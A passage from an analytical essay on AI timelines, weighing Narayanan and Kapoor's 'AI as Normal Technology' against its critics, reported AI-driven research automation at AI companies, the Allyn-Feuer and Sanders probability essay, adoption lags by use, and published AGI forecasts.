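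After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The report now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody asked the experts how likely they think rapid progress by 2030 is, so their estimate remains unknown.

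## What the record implies for AI timelines

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rank AI with electricity and the internet. They describe themselves as enthusiastic early users, but they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because companies first have to build products around each new capability, change how their staff work and get past regulation. Their argument is the most careful version of the slower-than-hype rule for AI, and critics have objected to every step of it.

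### Four clocks

*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws then adapt. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan listed a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | What measures it | What slows it |
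|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | Studies of people working with and without the tool | Capable systems are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Learning takes time, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Critics reply that a general enough AI could do much of the later work itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to jobs, whereas employers had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls fitting AI into existing work "near-trivial", because a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

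In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported that the accuracy of leading companies' models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy may succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, so that a company can hand it those tasks, or it may fail at random three times in ten on any task. Benchmarks give both agents the same score, but the second would complete a job made up of five such tasks only 17 percent of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

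### Where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people adopt AI slowly when its mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as their criminal risk, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool that Epic, a seller of hospital record systems, made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

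The AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious buyers, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without needing hospital approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that an American Medical Association survey, which found that most doctors used AI, counted transcribing dictated notes as AI use. About 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

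The surveys asked different questions, so neither refutes the other. Much of the dispute comes from treating doctors' private use of chatbots and hospitals' decisions to rely on software as the same thing. Private use has spread quickly, but none of the critics' medical examples shows hospitals adopting software any faster.

### Learning on the job

The third step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI will learn many valuable skills only as fast as people let it practise. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars took two decades, because engineers had to test them on real roads and could expand each trial only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many valuable skills resemble driving in this way.

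The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If so, the twenty years spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data today's AI needs, and that amount could fall.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said what would change his mind. He agreed that if AI could carry skills over from games and simulations to messy real tasks, it would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". An agent that reliably planned a wedding, even slowly and expensively, would also convince him.

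In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great discoveries that link unrelated fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas. Within five months, AI had been central to solving two of the Millennium Prize Problems. The proofs fit his broader view that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. But "nowhere close" now looks too strong, and the work computers can check turned out to include some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

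### Decades from when?

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that large effects will take decades is hard to score without a date, a weakness it shares with Amara's law. They tell the *AI 2027* forecasters that 2027 will look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview. In July, Narayanan spoke of "a couple of decades", which would mean the mid-2040s.

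Some critics accept that AI will change the economy slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects to calling AI normal. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it does, he argues, then almost by definition no jobs will remain.

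An AI that could do everything a drug researcher does would still have to wait for clinical trials, which Narayanan says often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of volunteers. The pandemic showed that money and urgency can shorten trials greatly, but only in unusual conditions.

Economic evidence doesn't yet settle the matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the lack of a large overall effect so far is consistent with slow adoption, but also with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first pay for complementary changes and see the gains only later.

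### Two different dates

Historical adoption lags are measured from when a technology first works. They can help estimate how long AI will take to change the economy once it has a given capability, but not when it will gain that capability.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They found it strange that interest in their earlier essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, because they didn't consider a weak model evidence for their view. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough shouldn't count against it.

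The simplest way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to add them:

date of economic effect = date of capability + adoption lag

This works only if the two terms are independent. They aren't if AI speeds up AI research, because the companies that build the technology are then also its first users. These companies face little regulation, know how to use the technology, and can use a new model the day it works. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones. The AI Futures Project expects this to start within two to ten years of mid-2025, and considers it the main disagreement.

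Cotra argued in her debate with Narayanan that the first drastic consequences of AI will come when the fastest adopters use it, even though AI won't have taken over every job until the most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, accept it. Economy-wide averages are therefore a poor guide to the early consequences she worries about.

### What the laboratories report

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code merged into its software. By September the share was more than 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. These figures are hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's statement in late 2025 that Anthropic had already reached 90 percent, unless the company was counting differently.

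Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work at the top level of the company's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still zero.

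OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Task lengths are based on how long the work would take a person. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gives scorers a promoter's forecast with a date they can check.

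None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. METR tried to estimate that in a report Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio, the report found that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and it attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Taken literally, this means the company would have made about 1.2 years of progress that year without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. Readers can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public.

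#### What still holds them back

Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart by listing things that people confuse. Delegating a task to AI doesn't automate it, automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He pointed to software companies, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

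His explanation is that programmers spend only about a third of their time writing and debugging code. They spend the rest working out what to build, and then testing it, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That factor is 1.5 when f is one third, 10 at 90 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. The last few percent therefore matter more than all the rest, and the two camps disagree about them. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over that work too.

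Judging which ideas are worth pursuing may be the hardest part to automate, because nobody can check the answer quickly. Narayanan adds that if every researcher relies on similar models, their ideas may become more alike, so individuals produce more while the field slows down. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also argues that friction will weaken the feedback loop. Some skeptics have good records as optimists, including Ramez Naam, who foresaw the fall in solar and battery costs long before most people and makes his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

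Narayanan told Cotra in their debate that he would substantially change his views if AI companies were giving their systems broad authority, such as leading teams and handling procurement. Claude's 26 percent is a step in that direction, but it covers supervised research. He and Kapoor also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. I would go further and say that the historical adoption record is close to irrelevant inside these companies, and anyone forecasting their progress has to use the measurements above, weak as they are.

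### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in the foundation Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is in use at scale.

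Neither was a reflexive skeptic. In June 2020, Allyn-Feuer wrote that mRNA and similar vaccines would probably work and be in wide use late that year, which the superforecasters doubted. In 2016, he predicted that driverless cars would not be near commercial use by 2021. He chose these examples himself and admits that other predictions went less well.

The essay lists ten things that must all happen and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The last column below illustrates how the numbers might change after three and a half years.

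| Step | 2023 estimate | Evidence by December 2026 | Illustrative revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find good enough algorithms | 60% | Strong progress in mathematics, code and research | 85% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | Partly tested, mostly where computers can check answers | 60% |
| It costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | Partly tested | 37% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Still open | 60% |
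| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | Under way | 70% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | Not so far, but lawmakers are proposing more | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't prompt a delay | 90% | Still open | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | Not so far | 75% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Not so far | 92% |
| Depression doesn't derail it | 95% | Not so far | 96% |
| All ten | 0.4% | | 3.3% |

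The revisions for war, pandemics and depression adjust for the time that has passed. Three and a half of the roughly twenty years are over, and if the risk is the same every year, a 70 percent chance of avoiding disruption over the whole period becomes 75 percent for the remaining years. The authors expected the risk of war to rise as AGI came closer, so 75 percent may be too high. On chips, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

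The probability assigned to running cost is the lowest, so it has the most room to rise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and they were 80 percent sure that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that. Hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times too expensive, and they expected it to improve by no more than a factor of 100. Better software would have to close the remaining gap of 1,000.

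If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, an 80 percent confidence range of four powers of ten either way means a standard deviation of about 3.1. The chance that AGI needs at least 1,000 times less computing than the brain is then the chance of landing at least 3/3.1 standard deviations below the middle, which is about 17 percent, close to their 16 percent.

Today's agents can do some tasks that take professionals hours, and they use far less hardware than the brain estimate implies. Lowering the middle of the estimate by a factor of 100 raises the chance to about 37 percent.

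#### When the factors move together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. The five technical steps multiply to 1.1 percent. If the numbers were instead stand-alone estimates, and the five steps shared a cause such as AI that speeds up all engineering, the steps would tend to happen together. The chance of all five could then be as high as 16 percent, the chance of the least likely one. Multiplying that by 0.38, the chance of avoiding all five derailments, gives 6 percent, fifteen times the published 0.4 percent.

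Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say they raised their estimates for chip factories and power plants because a world close to AGI would build them faster, and also raised their probabilities of war and regulation because AGI would be close. The weakest part of their conditioning is their doubt that AI would do much to speed up hardware, even in a world where the first two steps had succeeded and software could learn engineering faster than people.

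The essay also acknowledges that any framework with ten factors will almost certainly give low odds. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each have a combined probability of 11 percent, and at 90 percent each the combined probability is 35 percent. Few people are comfortable assigning 97 percent to an uncertain event, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. The essay is still more useful than most skepticism, because readers who disagree can see which probability they have to dispute.

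### Four uses and four lags

"Decades" is an average over uses that differ enormously. The seven features that go with fast or slow adoption can separate them.

| Use | Existing devices | One decider | Cheap to try | Small units | Clear gain | Low harm | Little reorganising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 6½ |
| Coding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 6 |
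| Hospital diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2½ |
| Physical work by general-purpose robots | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The lag here is the time from the start of a product's regular sales until half of its eventual users have adopted it. For the first two uses, most of that time has already passed. The AI Futures Project cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 62 percent of programmers said they used AI, about two years after GitHub's coding assistant went on general sale in 2022. For personal advice, four years is a reasonable guess, since about half of American adults had tried a chatbot after a little over three years, though not all of them for advice.

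For the slower uses of AI, adoption time can be estimated from Griliches's S-curve, on which the climb from 2.5 to 50 percent of the ceiling takes 3.7/b years, where b is the speed of adoption. Hospitals have bought diagnostic software for years, so the early phase is mostly over. If they adopt it as fast as generative AI spread at work (b = 0.29), the climb takes about 13 years. If they adopt it as fast as motors spread in factories (b = 0.14), it takes about 26.

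Better software alone may not help. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reviewed 12 deployments of clinical AI, including a newer version of Epic's sepsis tool that was much better at distinguishing sick patients from others in a 2026 test. It argues that such systems fail when hospitals haven't decided who acts on an alert and who is responsible for a mistake, and that clinicians then open alerts only to dismiss them. The problem is worse when a condition is rare. If 5 percent of patients have sepsis and a tool correctly classifies 85 percent of those with it and 85 percent of those without it, only 23 percent of its alerts are correct. *Meeting the Moment* attributes the decline of an earlier generation of diagnostic programs partly to tedious manual data entry and a lack of incentives.

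General-purpose robots have barely entered regular production. The early phase averaged 17 years for technologies that could directly replace something already in use. The total is about 26 years if adoption then grows as fast as it did for smartphones, and about 43 if it grows as slowly as it did for factory motors. Government funding cut the early phase to between 4 and 13 years in three wartime cases, and AI that is good at engineering might do the same, so 26 years is the better starting point.

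| Use | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| Coding | About 2 years, already past |
| Personal advice | About 4 years |
| Hospital diagnosis | 13 to 26 years |
| Physical work | 26 to 43 years, less with heavy public funding |

These lags are for adoption. Intensity of use takes longer, even in coding.

### Who expects AGI, and what they mean by it

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
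| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2025 | AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people | 2027 to 2035 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
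| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Nearly all work, including physical work, at human cost and in wide use | 0.4% by 2043 |

Legg calls his 65 percent figure provisional. Digg reported it in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, and The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's figure in *'It's Soon'*.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the probability of that at 80 percent and, if it happens, gave a 25 percent chance that it will be by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers the chance by 2050 to 40 percent, and the total reaches 50 percent around 2057. However, a panel may take years to agree that AGI exists, so AGI could arrive earlier than these dates suggest.

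The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The panel's forecasts include the possibility that a government does slow it down.

Different definitions can't explain most of the spread in forecasts. Hassabis sets a demanding standard, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could work out general relativity, which almost no professional at the 90th percentile could do. Yet his forecast date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's.

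The 2023 essay allows a rough estimate of how much of its gap with the panel comes from their different definitions. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, allows a cost of up to five times that of human labour and doesn't require wide use. Removing the essay's steps for robots and chip production, and loosening its cost limit by a factor of five, raises Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate from 0.4 to about 2 percent. The panel's numbers imply about 27 percent by 2043. The definition therefore accounts for a factor of about five, and the remaining factor of about thirteen is disagreement about how likely the same outcome is.

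People also disagree when they use roughly the same definition. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The author could guess the direction of the next change and took that as a reason to update immediately.
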